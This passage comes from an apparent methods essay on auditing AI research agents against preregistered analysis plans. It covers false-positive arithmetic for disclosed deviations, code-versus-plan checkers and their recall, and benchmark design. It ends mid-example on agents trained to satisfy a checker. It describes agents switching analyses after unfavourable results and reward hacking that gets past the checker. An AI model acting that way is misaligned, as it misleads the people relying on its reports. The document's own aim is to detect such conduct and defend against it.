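With agents as the programmers, it is practical to run the test on every plan, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the plan is specific. Two copies of the same language model may fill a gap in the same way because they share the same tendencies. If the plan reads "adjust for earlier sleep", both may use the average of all available nights, and the operator would wrongly conclude that the plan had specified it. The agent that runs the real study could later choose the last three nights without contradicting the text. Using models from different companies would reduce this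 risk, as would asking each programmer to list every assumption it had to make. Disagreement doesn't prove that the plan is vague either, because one of the programs may have a bug.

Once the two programs agree, the operator can lock one of them together with the written plan, so that the agent can't later choose a convenient reading of the text. Bakker and colleagues scored operational choices at least 2 out of 3 when a shared analysis script covered them.

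### Correcting for every admissible analysis

If the study is already over and the only plan is vague, the checker can list every analysis the plan allows and require a result that stays significant after correcting for all of them. With Bonferroni's correction, the threshold for the 48 analyses would be 0.05 / 48, or about 0.001. The walking study's chance of detecting a modest effect would then fall from 74% to about 25%.

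Because the employer assigned workers to the programme at random, a checker with the data can use a fairer method, which allows for the correlation between the tests:

1. Shuffle the labels that show who was in the programme, so that any link between the programme and sleep is due to chance.
2. Run all 48 analyses and record the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Set the threshold at the value that the smallest p-value falls below in only 5% of the shuffles.

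The checker can also use the same shuffles to measure how much the plan's vagueness could raise the false-positive rate. If at least one of the 48 analyses gives p below 0.05 in 20% of the shuffles, an agent free to choose among the analyses could have a false-positive rate of 20%, instead of the 5% the reader assumes.

The weak point is the list of permitted analyses, because "suitable characteristics" has no natural limit. With ten possible covariates, there are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to include or omit them, and the plan would permit 12,288 analyses instead of 48. Two honest checkers could set quite different thresholds for the same report, so the operator should decide who draws up the list and what counts as a reasonable option before seeing which analysis the agent chose. Writing a precise plan in the first place is much easier, and it keeps the full 74% chance of detecting the effect.

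### When the data surprise the analyst

The main argument against very detailed plans is that they can force an analyst to do something foolish. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that following a preregistration strictly can lock researchers into a faulty plan, and that departing from it may make the conclusions more valid. It illustrates this by simulating strict, flexible and no preregistration, with a million repeated tests of the difference between two populations. The faulty wristbands in the walking study are an example of a surprise that can make a detailed plan foolish to follow.

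A plan can deal with many such surprises through conditional rules. A rule might require the agent to treat any night with more than 20 hours of recorded sleep as missing, or to switch to a named alternative model if more than 15% of workers have too few nights. A deterministic check can test both conditions. These rules add flexibility, but even a plan with ten exact branches still permits only one analysis for any given dataset. A rule such as "If assumptions are violated, use a suitable alternative" could permit several, because it doesn't specify what counts as a violation or which alternative to use.

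A conditional rule can be precise and still be bad. The rule "If the two-sided p-value is between 0.05 and 0.10 and the effect is in the expected direction, use a one-sided test" raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 7.5%. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* warns that data-dependent decisions invalidate the inference unless the analyst accounts for them, and writing them down in advance isn't enough. The operator can test for the problem by running the whole set of rules on shuffled data and counting how often it gives a positive result. Allowing only conditions that ignore who was in the programme, such as the number of missing nights among all workers combined, also helps.

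For surprises that no rule covers, the plan can require the agent to run the original analysis anyway and report it beside the amended one. The result with the faulty wristbands may be nonsense, but the reader can see how much the change altered the answer.

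## When does a disclosed deviation still bias the result?

An agent can deviate from a precise plan and disclose the deviation. In the earlier walking-study example, the agent raises the exclusion limit from four nights to six after seeing p = 0.12 with four and p = 0.04 with six. Its report could give only the six-night result, disclose the new limit and truthfully cite the wristband's manual. Researchers disagree about whether that disclosure is enough.

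### Two views of disclosure

On one view, researchers may change a plan as long as they declare and explain the change. COMPare applied this rule to clinical trials. The Leibniz Institute for Psychology, in the instructions for its *PreReg* deviation form, calls deviations "quite normal" and accepts that they can improve a study, provided researchers report them all. The Center for Open Science describes a preregistration as a plan, not a prison. Another argument is that researchers will probably stop admitting changes if they expect to be punished for it. Willroth and Atherton urge reviewers and editors not to penalise authors simply for reporting deviations.

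On the other view, disclosure informs the reader of the selection but doesn't undo it. If the agent kept the six-night limit because it gave a lower p-value, then 0.04 overstates the evidence even if the agent explains the change. Siow and colleagues take this view in RIDAR, their checker for agents' logs. Their definition of an outcome-dependent design change includes the rule that disclosing a change "does not make it pre-registered". They also instruct RIDAR's second agent, the Verifier, that disclosure in the final report can narrow a finding but can't excuse a claim that is still too strong. An agent that disclosed the new limit but still presented p = 0.04 as confirmation of its hypothesis would remain in violation. RIDAR's questions make an exception for late changes that fix a demonstrated error.

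The two views are mostly about different questions. A declared change is good evidence that the agent reported its work honestly, but readers can interpret the p-value in the usual way only if the way the agent decided on the change didn't affect its meaning.

### How a deviation changes the severity of a test

In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), the psychologist Daniël Lakens proposes judging each deviation by how it affects the severity of the test, meaning the test's capacity to prove a claim wrong if the claim is false. In his textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency*, he adds that a severe test must also be likely to support a claim that is true. A study with too few participants does not meet this second requirement, even if the analyst follows the plan exactly.

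Lakens separates severity from validity, which is roughly how close the conclusion is to the truth. The two can move in different directions:

- Removing the eleven workers with faulty wristbands makes the conclusion more valid. If the agent does it without comparing the two groups, the test is no less severe, and probably more so, because the false readings could have hidden a real effect.
- Raising the limit to six nights after seeing both p-values may also make the conclusion more valid, since the longer records are better. But the test is less severe, because the agent had a second chance to find an effect.
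- Switching to self-rated sleep quality after hours of sleep showed nothing makes the test less severe and also changes the question.

Lakens accepts that researchers may sometimes give up some severity for a more valid conclusion. He asks them to state when, where and why they deviated from their plan, and to assess how the deviation affected the test. He also points out that a test that deviates from a registered plan is usually more severe than an unregistered one. This seems right for a study with one or two changes, but it is less reassuring for an agent that can try dozens of analyses in an afternoon.

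### An honest report with almost twice the error rate

We can calculate the loss of severity for a simple policy. The analyst runs the planned test. If it isn't significant, the analyst runs one alternative, for a reason that is true, and reports the change. Suppose the programme has no effect and the two tests are independent. The planned test gives a false positive 5% of the time. In the other 95% of studies, the alternative gets its own 5% chance:

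false-positive rate = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975

The rate falls as the correlation between the two test statistics rises.

| Correlation between the tests | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.75% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% |
| 0.9 | 7.0% |
| 1 | 5% |

Changing an exclusion limit will usually put a study near the bottom of the table, and changing the outcome may put it near the top. The one-sided test that *Preregistration and Transparency* warns about reaches 10%, slightly above the top of the table, because the analyst switches only when the new test is certain to succeed.

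If 1,000 studies of programmes that don't work each followed this policy with independent tests, about 50 would find an effect with the planned test. The other 950 would go on to the alternative test, and 47 or 48 of those would find an effect, for a total of about 97 false positives instead of 50. A checker that looks only for undisclosed changes would approve all of these false positives. Where a study used the alternative test, the checker would compare the plan with the code, find the new exclusion limit and the sentence that discloses it, and correctly report no undisclosed change.

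Checking the reason would not help either. The manual's advice is the same in all 1,000 studies, but the agent acts on it only in the 950 where the planned test failed. A true reason can justify the new limit without explaining why the agent looked for one. Most datasets also allow several defensible changes. With three independent alternatives instead of one, the false-positive rate would be 18.5%. A language model could easily write an accurate justification for each alternative.

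### Does allowing deviations defeat the purpose?

Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, starts from the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severity, which Lakens also uses. On that account, a test with a 5% false-positive rate can support a claim with a severity of at least 0.95. Under the policy above, the figure drops to 0.9025.

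We know that figure only because we stipulated the policy. Rubin argues that when a procedure lets researchers deviate whenever the data suggest a more valid analysis, nobody knows how often they would deviate across repetitions of the study. The false-positive rate therefore rises by an unknown amount, and he concludes that a registered plan of this kind is no more informative about a test's severity than no plan. The objection applies even to a study that followed its plan, since the analyst might have deviated if the data had been different.

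This is a strong objection to basing the main conclusion on whichever analysis the researcher ends up preferring. It is weaker if the conclusion always rests on the planned test and other analyses are reported separately. The planned test then keeps its 5% false-positive rate whatever the researcher does next, as long as its own assumptions hold.

Rubin also argues that error rates are irrelevant on Karl Popper's account of severity. Popper compares how probable the evidence is with and without the hypothesis:

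severity = P(evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge) / P(evidence given background knowledge alone)

If the probability of better sleep were 0.8 with the hypothesis and 0.4 without it, the ratio of the two would be 2 whether the agent had planned the analysis or found it on its fifth attempt. Popper relied on other scientists to criticise biased work, which may be reasonable for a theory that many laboratories will test. But an employer deciding whether to pay for a walking programme after reading one report has more reason to care how often such reports are wrong.

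### Reporting the change so that readers can judge it

Willroth and Atherton designed a table for reporting deviations, with one row for each. Researchers choose the type, reason and timing from fixed lists, quote the registration's original wording, describe what they did instead, and explain how the change might affect a reader's interpretation. Here is how the agent might fill in the row for the exclusion limit.

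| Field | Entry for the walking study |
|---|---|
| Type | Inclusion or exclusion criteria |
| Reason | Researchers gained new knowledge |
| Timing | After the results of the planned analysis were known |
| Original wording | "Exclude workers with fewer than four recorded nights." |
| Description | Excluded workers with fewer than six recorded nights, following the wristband's manual |
| Reader impact | The planned limit gave p = 0.12 and the new one p = 0.04, so the conclusion depends on the change |

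This is far more useful than the agent's original sentence because the timing and the two p-values let the reader discount the result. The last two entries would be the same in a dishonest study and an honest one.

Willroth and Atherton fill in the table with examples from their own research. In one, the registration said the researchers would divide age by ten, but they didn't. They made the change after gaining access to the data but before seeing results. Dividing by ten affects only the units, so skipping this step could not have made an effect significant.

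In another case, the registration grouped places into three levels of rurality but didn't specify whether the model should treat rurality as a numeric variable or as separate categories. The first author treated it as numeric, and the team switched to categories after seeing the results. Switching at that point is normally a warning sign, but the team reported both versions, and the same effects were significant in each.

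They also advise on when to deviate. Some changes are unavoidable, for instance when nobody collected a planned variable. Others clearly improve the study, such as replacing a model whose assumptions the data violate. If a change is only a matter of preference, like a reviewer's favourite model, they recommend keeping the planned analysis as the main one and adding the alternative as a supplement. They advise against arbitrary changes, such as switching to a one-sided test. Once the results are known, researchers shouldn't update the registration and should report the change in the article.

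The table's weakness is that the people who made the change also report its timing and likely impact. If an agent made the change, a checker could take the timing from the agent's log and calculate the impact by running both the planned and the changed analysis.

### How often authors disclose

Human researchers seldom disclose every deviation. Claesen and colleagues (2021) examined the 27 psychology studies mentioned at the start, and over a third of the studies with deviations disclosed none. Willroth and Atherton also report that 89% of the 25 studies with deviations left at least one undisclosed. That can't be exactly right, because no whole number out of 25 rounds to 89%. The figure would fit 24 of all 27 studies, in which case only one of the 25 disclosed everything.

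Authors who were asked why they hadn't disclosed a deviation said that a reviewer had suggested it, that it was an honest mistake such as a typing error in the plan, or that it seemed too minor to mention. These explanations are plausible, but they don't rule out selection based on the results. A reviewer who suggests a different analysis has usually seen the results already.

The sample is small and comes from the early years of preregistration in psychology. Cummins and colleagues cite later work by van den Akker and colleagues (2023, 2024) as further evidence that papers often don't disclose deviations. The pooled disclosure rate for changed outcomes, mostly from clinical trials, was even lower, at under 20%.

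Willroth and Atherton surveyed 34 journal editors, who estimated on average that 82% of preregistered studies deviate from their plans and that 55% report at least one deviation. These estimates were fairly close to the figures in Claesen's sample, 93% and 59%. Yet only 9% of the editors said that their journal instructs reviewers to check for deviations.

Disclosing one deviation doesn't show that a study has disclosed them all. Most of the studies that admitted one had apparently left out others, so it is still worthwhile to look for undisclosed changes.

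### What the checker should ask instead

A checker should record whether the agent disclosed a deviation, and also whether the agent decided on the change before seeing the result. The checker can often work out the order from the agent's log. Fixed code can find the line where the planned test first printed its estimate, and a model judge can find where the agent first proposed the new limit. The checker also has to look for earlier signs of the result, such as a chart of average sleep in each group. If the agent saw one before proposing the limit, the checker should treat the change as informed by the result, even if the agent had not yet calculated a p-value.

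The detector should also check that the report gives the planned analysis alongside the new one. APA advises authors to report every planned analysis, whether or not it was significant. With both results, a reader can apply Bonferroni's correction, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.025 for two tests. The agent's p-value of 0.04 would then not be significant.

Together, these checks distinguish several kinds of disclosed deviation. A change made before any result was visible needs no penalty. If the agent changed the analysis afterwards but both versions agree, as in the rurality example, the change makes little difference. If they disagree, the conclusion should follow the planned analysis, and the report should label the other as exploratory. The checker should fail a report that omits a completed planned analysis, even if it explains the replacement candidly.

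Sometimes the planned analysis is impossible or plainly wrong, and no earlier version is worth keeping. The reader then needs to know whether the agent would have made the same change if the result had been favourable, for example whether it would still have opened the manual after getting p = 0.01 with the four-night limit. The reader can't tell from one run, because the agent saw only one result.

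### Comparing deviations after good and bad results

An operator can check whether an agent's changes to its analysis depend on the result by resetting the agent and repeating the study with different results. The changes raise the false-positive rate if the agent makes them mainly after unfavourable results, but they needn't if it makes them equally often after favourable and unfavourable ones.

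Let *u* be the share of unfavourable results after which the agent switches to the alternative, and *f* the share of favourable results after which it does. Let *q* be the chance that only the alternative is significant when there is no real effect. If the agent bases its conclusion on the last analysis it ran, then

false-positive rate = 5% + (*u* − *f*) × *q*

Switching tests after a bad result creates a false positive if only the alternative test is significant, while switching after a good result removes one if only the planned test is significant. Because both tests have a 5% false positive rate, these two situations are equally likely, and the effects cancel on average if the agent switches equally often after bad results (*u*) and good ones (*f*). If the tests are independent, each situation has a probability (*q*) of 4.75%, so an agent that always switches after a bad result and never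 after a good one has a false positive rate of 9.75%. An agent that switches after 30% of bad results and 10% of good ones has a rate of about 6%.

To estimate *u* and *f* in the walking study, the operator could again shuffle the programme labels. One shuffle might make the programme look helpful, with p = 0.01 on the planned test, while another gives p = 0.30. Both versions would contain the same sleep records, including the short ones and those from faulty wristbands, so the agent would have the same honest reasons to change its exclusions. The operator would then randomly assign one version to each fresh run and count the runs in which the agent deviated from the plan after seeing the result.

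The sample needed depends on the size of the difference. These figures give a standard two-sided test an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Deviates after a favourable result | Deviates after an unfavourable result | Runs needed with each result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20 |
| 10% | 30% | 62 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 10% | 15% | 686 |

Miao and colleagues reported a cost of $1.68 per analysis, so the 124 runs in the second row would cost about $210. The last row is probably not worth paying for, because a difference of five percentage points would add less than a quarter of a percentage point to the false-positive rate if the agent had only one alternative. Results from a single dataset may also reflect that dataset more than the agent, so a serious test would use several studies and need more runs.

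Luo and colleagues used the same logic when they reversed only the test scores and found that two research systems chose different versions of a project. But they measured which version each system selected, not how often an agent deviated from a registered plan. RIDAR's findings don't include the comparison either, because Siow and colleagues ask whether a change followed an unfavourable result and so have no matching rate for favourable ones.

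A difference between the two rates wouldn't prove that the agent meant to mislead. Looking for bugs after an unexpected failure is sensible, and careful human analysts do it too. But the formula doesn't depend on motive. An agent that looks for errors only after bad results will correct the mistakes that hid an effect and keep those that created one.

The rates don't show whether the result caused a particular deviation. If the agent deviates after 30% of bad results and 10% of good ones, about two thirds of its deviations after bad results probably wouldn't have happened otherwise, but the figures don't show which. To test a single case, the operator could restore the agent's log to the point just before it saw the result, substitute a favourable one, and let it continue 20 times. If the agent makes the same change, raising the limit to six nights, in 18 of the 20 continuations, the bad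 result probably wasn't the cause. The operator would have to replace the data as well as the displayed result, because the agent could otherwise notice the mismatch when it reran the test.

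## Which changes does a checker miss because they are worded or coded differently?

Comparing an agent's deviations after good and bad results works only if the checker can recognise a deviation. Most examples so far, such as a limit of six nights instead of four, have been easy to recognise. But how similar two analyses look doesn't always show whether they compute the same thing.

### A rule that does nothing and a rule that seems to be missing

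Suppose the plan for the walking study excludes workers with fewer than four recorded nights, and 22 of the 300 workers have between one and three. The agent's analysis script contains this rule, and the report repeats it. But an earlier data-preparation script has already filled in each missing night with the worker's average, so every worker now has seven nights and the rule removes nobody. A checker that compares the plan with the report, or with the line of code that applies the rule, will find that they match.

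In another run, the preparation script removes the 22 workers before saving the file, and the analysis script has no exclusion rule. A checker that reads only the analysis script would report that the agent ignored the planned exclusion. That would be a false alarm, because the right 278 workers enter the statistical model.

A checker can settle both cases with the list of workers whose data went into the model, which software can save whenever a model runs. If all 300 workers are on the list, the exclusion failed, even if the code appears to perform it. If the list has the right 278, the exclusion took place somewhere. Filling in missing values too early is an ordinary programming mistake, so the checker doesn't have to assume anything about the agent's motives.

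Sometimes it takes algebra to recognise a harmless rewrite. Suppose the plan tests hours of sleep in week 8, adjusting for sleep before the programme, and the agent instead tests the *change* in sleep since before the programme, with the same adjustment. Under the five-element definition of an outcome, the metric has changed. Let *Y* be a worker's sleep in week 8, *B* the same worker's sleep beforehand, and *T* equal 1 for workers in the programme and 0 for the others. The planned model is

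*Y* = *a* + *bT* + *cB* + error

Subtracting *B* from both sides gives the agent's model:

*Y* − *B* = *a* + *bT* + (*c* − 1)*B* + error

The programme's effect, *b*, and the error are the same in both, so ordinary regression will give the same effect estimate and p-value on any dataset. But if the agent also drops the adjustment for earlier sleep, the two analyses will usually give different results.

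### Comparing the wording

Before chatbots, researchers tried to detect switched outcomes by measuring how similar two descriptions were. Koroleva, Kamath and Paroubek (2019) drew on 3,938 trial papers to build the collection of outcome pairs that Ajdovec and colleagues later used. They tested several similarity measures. Some count matching letters or word stems, some compare vectors, and others use the distance between two terms in a hierarchy of medical or general concepts. Each measure produces a score, and any pair that scores above a chosen cut-off counts as a match.

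Shared words are a poor guide to whether two outcomes match, as two pairs from the collection show. "A reduction in depression" and "GDS scores" have no words in common, but they match because the GDS is a depression scale. The annotator labelled "pain severity and knee range of motion" and "pain" as different, even though they share a word, because the second leaves out half of the planned outcome.

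The best of the older approaches that Ajdovec and colleagues tried was a small language model that turns sentences into vectors. Its precision and recall imply that it accepted about 19% of the mismatched pairs and rejected 14% of the matching ones. Their best combination of three newer language models accepted only about 7% of the mismatched pairs but rejected 21% of the matching ones. The newer models would therefore miss fewer switched outcomes but raise more false alarms about faithfully reported ones.

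### Comparing the description with the code

A model judge can also read the code. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested 22 language models on 635 mismatches between scientific papers and their code. Ninety-two were real, taken from complaints on the code-sharing site GitHub and from attempts to reproduce published work. OpenAI's GPT-5 created the other 543 by editing code. The best models found 46.7% of the real mismatches.

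The models were best at noticing when the code lacked a step that the paper described, and worst at noticing when the code contained an important step that the paper never mentioned. Baumgärtner and Gurevych's explanation is that every method described in a paper should appear in the code, but much of the code is routine and doesn't belong in the paper. In the walking study, a checker could easily look for each planned exclusion but would find it harder to spot an extra line of code that removes workers with unusually short sleep.

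False alarms were less common, but some came from differences in naming. In a sample of 20 papers, people checked the flags that didn't correspond to a known mismatch. They judged 94% of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to be correct, but only 67% of those from the smaller open model GPT-OSS 20B. The smaller model sometimes failed to recognise the same variable when the paper and the code used different names for it.

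The 46.7% may overstate how well these models would do on new research. When the team withheld the paper and supplied only the code, the leading models still found about half as many real mismatches as they had with the paper. The code's documentation sometimes described the method, and the models may have remembered well-known papers from training, which they couldn't do with an agent's unpublished study.

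*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) got better results by searching in both directions. Some of its agents extract claims from a paper and look for them in its code, while others start from the code and look for a description in the paper. The table shows the results with GPT-5.4 on the 92 real mismatches. The false-flag counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Method | Mismatches found (of 92) | False flags | Precision |
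|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 54 | 5 | 92% |
| Several agents, both directions | 69 | 24 | 74% |
| Full Dude system | 74 | 5 | 94% |

Searching in both directions found more mismatches, but at first it also produced far more false flags. Sometimes an agent assumed one way to implement a general description and flagged code that used another valid way. A checker that required the exclusion rule to appear in the analysis script would make the same mistake. In the full system, an agent with access to the paper challenges such readings, and the agents recheck the code. Filters also remove routine code that a paper needn't describe.

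The precision figures leave out flags that seemed valid but weren't among the 92 known mismatches, and another language model did much of the scoring. A smaller test on 20 recent papers had similar results. Dude raised 45 valid flags and three invalid ones, while a single agent raised 29 valid flags and three invalid ones. Nobody knows how many mismatches in those papers both systems missed.

CodeBot, a tool from Cummins, Elson and DeVito, makes the same comparison in statistical research. Cummins describes it in a post for Oxford's Bennett Institute (2026). It looks for discrepancies such as a model that the paper describes wrongly, an adjustment variable that appears only in the code, and categories coded in the reverse of the order the paper assumes. Reversed categories are especially serious because they could make a harmful treatment appear beneficial. The team tried the prototype on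 papers and public code from OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing health records. Cummins writes that it performs well, but gives no figures. A Swiss grant will fund its development and evaluation for four years from 2027.

Cummins also reports early results in which RegCheck was more than 90% accurate at detecting outcome switching in COMPare's trials and found some cases that the human coders had missed. He doesn't specify whether the 90% refers to recall, precision or overall agreement, so the figure is hard to compare with the other results.

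CodeBot and the systems tested on SciCoQA compare code with a finished paper, not with a plan. *rTaste* (2026), which evaluates the judgement of research agents, comes closer to what a plan checker needs. A model judge receives the registration of an experiment, the notes of the agent that implemented it, and the files and output from a run on a fresh machine. It must list every departure from the registration, including any that the notes leave out, and decide whether each could have changed the result. That decision separates a renamed variable from a changed exclusion limit, but the judge must still infer the effect of a departure by reading.

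### Running both analyses on the same data

It is often easier to run two programs than to decide by reading whether they do the same thing. The checker needs a reference program that follows the plan, perhaps one of those that independent programmers wrote to test whether the plan was specific. It can then compare the reference with the agent's code:

1. Create synthetic data with the same columns as the real files, including awkward cases such as a worker with three recorded nights.
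2. Give the same raw files to both programs, and run every preparation script as well as the final analysis.
3. Compare the workers included, their outcome values, the estimated effect and the p-value.
4. If the results differ, find the first step at which the two programs diverge.

Adding one synthetic worker with three nights to the data would expose the rule that removes nobody, because the reference program drops that worker and the agent's code doesn't. The run that excluded workers during preparation would pass, as long as the checker started from the raw files. The model of change in sleep would produce a different outcome value for each worker than the reference program does, but the same estimated effect and p-value, so a checker should not treat every difference at an intermediate step as a deviation in the final test.

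Running the programs doesn't show which of them is wrong, so someone still has to compare the diverging step with the plan.

The checker should also run both programs on the real data to see whether the change affected this study's result. If every worker wore the wristband on all seven nights, limits of four and six nights would give the same result, even though a test on synthetic data would show that the agent changed the rule.

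### Why no method can settle every case

No general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same output. To see why, suppose such a procedure existed. Take any program, *H*, and write two others. Program *A* runs *H*, ignores its output and then carries out the planned sleep analysis. Program *B* carries out only the sleep analysis. *A* and *B* give the same results if *H* finishes, but *A* never produces a result if *H* runs forever.

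We could therefore use the procedure to determine whether any given program eventually finishes, by comparing *A* with *B*. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so a universal test of equivalence can't exist either.

We can still prove some pairs of analyses equivalent, as the algebra above did for two regression models. Most analysis scripts also finish reliably, and a study of 300 workers has finitely many possible datasets if each measurement has a fixed number of digits. In principle, a checker could run both scripts on every possible dataset. But a single yes-or-no column for 300 people allows 2^300 datasets, or about 2 × 10^90, so in practice it can test only a tiny fraction.

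One dataset on which the programs disagree is enough to prove that they aren't equivalent, but agreement provides weaker evidence. Suppose two programs disagree on a share *d* of the datasets that a random generator produces. The chance that *n* of these datasets reveal no difference is

(1 − *d*)^*n*

If the programs disagree on 5% of the datasets, 59 tests have about a 95% chance of exposing the difference. If they disagree on 1%, the same chance requires 299 tests. But if the generator never creates a worker with fewer than four nights, no number of tests will reveal anything about the exclusion rule. The checker should therefore add cases on either side of every limit in the plan. It should also record which lines of code ran, because the tests give no information about a line that never ran.

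CONFIRM mostly avoids this problem because the same scripts run every plan, so a checker only has to compare the settings. An agent that writes its own code has more freedom, but its work is harder to verify.

### Numbers that agree and are still wrong

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a single-author preprint by Zhaohe Dong from November 2026, compares several kinds of check. An AI agent designed and ran the studies, and AI models made all the ratings. The tests of the programs don't depend on those ratings, but the explanations of what the checkers missed do.

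One study used 74 small scientific programs that gave correct results. An agent wrote a report for each, with a log of the run, a results file, and a note beside every number showing where it came from. It then made a faulty copy of each report. In 49 copies, the report, results and log disagreed somewhere. In the other 25, the agent wrote the same wrong number into all three, so they agreed with one another but not with the program.

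| Check | Inconsistent reports flagged (of 49) | Consistently wrong reports flagged (of 25) | Clean reports flagged (of 74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing numbers to their sources | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Model judge, four readings | Not a separate test | 23 | 12 |

The deterministic check traced each number back to the cited file. It found every disagreement but could not detect a number that was wrong everywhere it appeared. The model judge found most of those by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. But two of its 23 correct flags came from faulty calculations. The judge's results on the 49 inconsistent reports aren't independent of the deterministic check, because the judge had already seen that check's findings.

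The judge could do these calculations because the programs and inputs were small. It could not work through a regression on 300 workers this way. Rerunning the program is more practical, and in this study it exposed all but four of the 74 faults. Those four were missed because the results were very close to zero, and the comparison used the default settings of NumPy, a Python library, which treat two numbers as equal if they differ by less than about 0.00000001. A value of 0.000000000001 would therefore "match" one a thousand times larger. A checker should set the tolerance according to the size of the expected result.

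Running both analyses also fails to detect errors in the data they share. If someone has swapped two columns in the raw file, both programs will read the wrong values and their results will still match. Dong tested this kind of fault on 140 altered data tables. Fixed rules based on the tables' documentation flagged 92, a model judge flagged 65, and the two together flagged 112. The judge flagged some swapped columns and mixed units that the rules had missed, but it flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows or the 20 with some outcome values shuffled between rows.

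### Reading the same code again and again

A model judge may miss a fault on its first reading but detect it on its second or eighth. Dong measured this on 110 faulty Python functions and 150 correct ones. The faulty functions had passed a set of visible tests and failed only a hidden set, so their faults were harder to detect than typical bugs. The judge received the specification, the visible tests and the code.

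| Readings | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight, usual instructions | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Eight, with one extra instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% |
| Twenty, from three models | 48.2% | 36.0% |

A function counted as flagged if any reading reported a serious fault. With the usual instructions, recall rose from 10.7% after one reading to 30.0% after eight, and the eighth reading still added almost two percentage points. Adding an instruction to look for behaviour that the visible tests don't cover doubled recall but more than doubled the false-alarm rate. If one function in ten were faulty, only about 17% of the flags from eight readings with the usual instructions would be correct.

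The judge's false alarms also depended on how the task described the code. In a separate study, Dong used scientific programs in which each function performed one step of a larger problem. When the task described the whole problem, the judge flagged 68.7% of the correct functions, in some cases because one function didn't solve all of it. Describing only the relevant step reduced false alarms to 36.0%, but also reduced recall from 87.7% to 72.8%. A plan checker could make the same error if it expected one script to carry out the entire plan.

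In the study of Python functions, the three models missed 57 of the 110 faults in all twenty readings. For 44 of these, two AI raters agreed that the specification didn't settle what the function should have done. The hidden tests checked for a behaviour that the specification didn't require. A checker has the same problem when an analysis plan is vague.

The figure of 44 is less reliable than the recall figures. The raters classified the faults after the results were known, and an earlier classification had attributed most of the same misses to cases that the visible tests didn't cover. One rater was the agent that ran the study, and the other was a model whose misses helped define the 57. A third model, asked a somewhat different question, counted 38. Judges could also notice faults despite an unclear specification. With more models and readings, they flagged 43 of the 68 faults that the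 raters put in this category at least once, though a flag doesn't prove that the judge identified the right problem.

### What a fair benchmark needs

Planted deviations can be easier to find than natural ones. Dong's agent inserted faults into 92 working functions, and the model judge flagged 90 of them in eight readings. It had flagged only 33 of the 110 faults that arose naturally. The two sets came from different programming problems, so the comparison isn't exact, but a checker's score on planted faults can't substitute for its recall on real ones.

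*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) deals with part of this problem by removing easy cases from its experiment, which tests whether checking software helps machine-learning researchers find errors in an AI-written paper. The team first discarded planted errors that made large, obvious changes to the text, which left 36. One group of researchers then received the code and the paper, while another also received the research agent's saved work and AI agents to help audit it. Comparing the groups tests whether a checker is useful to the people who have to act on its flags, which recall alone doesn't measure.

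A benchmark for plan checkers should also include harmless rewrites. Otherwise, a checker could get a high score by flagging anything that looks different from the plan. The table gives examples from the walking study.

| What the agent did | Effect on the planned test | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded the right workers in the preparation script | None | No deviation |
| Filled in missing nights before applying the exclusion rule | Keeps 22 workers who should have been excluded | Deviation |
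| Tested change in sleep, adjusting for earlier sleep | None | Harmless rewrite |
| Tested change in sleep without the adjustment | Changes the statistical model | Deviation |
| Recorded sleep in minutes instead of hours | Only the units change | Harmless rewrite |

Test designers could pair each deviation with a harmless rewrite that changes about as much text or code, and give credit only if the checker flags the deviation and passes the rewrite. A checker that flags everything or nothing would then score zero. The number of pairs also matters, because a checker that raises no false alarms on 50 harmless rewrites could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of nearly 6%.

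Where possible, the answer key should come from running the programs, and algebra or a human expert should confirm that a supposedly harmless rewrite is harmless. Unchanged items need checking too. Dong's model judge flagged 12 of the 74 clean reports, and eight of those flags identified real mistakes in how the agent had built the reports. Counting those eight as false alarms would have wrongly lowered the judge's score.

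Some cases have no single correct verdict because the plan doesn't settle the question. The benchmark should score these separately and give the checker credit for identifying what the plan leaves open. It should also include deviations from real agent runs, in realistic proportions, and keep some studies private so that developers can't tune their checkers to them.

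## What happens when agents are trained to satisfy the checker?

Nearly all the accuracy figures so far come from agents that gained nothing by passing the check. That would change if developers used the checker's verdict as a reward in training. They already do something similar with language models in rubric-based reinforcement learning, where a model judge scores each answer against a list of criteria and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this a standard method for tasks without verifiable answers. The criteria for a research agent could easily include "reports the planned primary outcome".

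### How a verdict becomes a reward

A common training method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. Applied to the walking study, it would work like this:

1. The agent attempts the study several times and makes somewhat different choices each time.
2. Each attempt earns a reward that depends on its result and the checker's verdict.
3. Software compares each reward with the rest of the group:

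   advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

4. The software adjusts the model so that choices from attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those from attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a positive finding earns a reward of 1, and the checker subtracts 2 when it catches a switched outcome. Out of eight attempts, six find nothing and score 0, one reports a positive finding and scores 1, and one switches to a positive outcome, is caught, and scores −1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 2 and the caught one −2. Training then reinforces whatever the successful attempt did. It may have found a real effect with a precise plan, or written a plan so loose that some result was likely to fit. Loose plans can become more common without the agent intending it.

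If agents haven't been trained on the checker, a clean verdict may be a fair sign of careful work. Training on the checker favours every way of getting a clean verdict, including some that make the research worse. This could produce a Goodhart effect, in which a measure becomes a less useful guide once it is used as a target. *RubricArmor* (2026) defines the resulting problem, reward hacking, as a rise in an imperfect substitute reward that lowers the true objective.

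### A worked example

Suppose the walking study has ten independent outcomes and the programme affects none of them. The rewards are the same as before, and the checker catches 80% of switches with no false alarms.

An agent that names one outcome and sticks to it has a 5% chance of a false positive, so it earns 0.05 on average.

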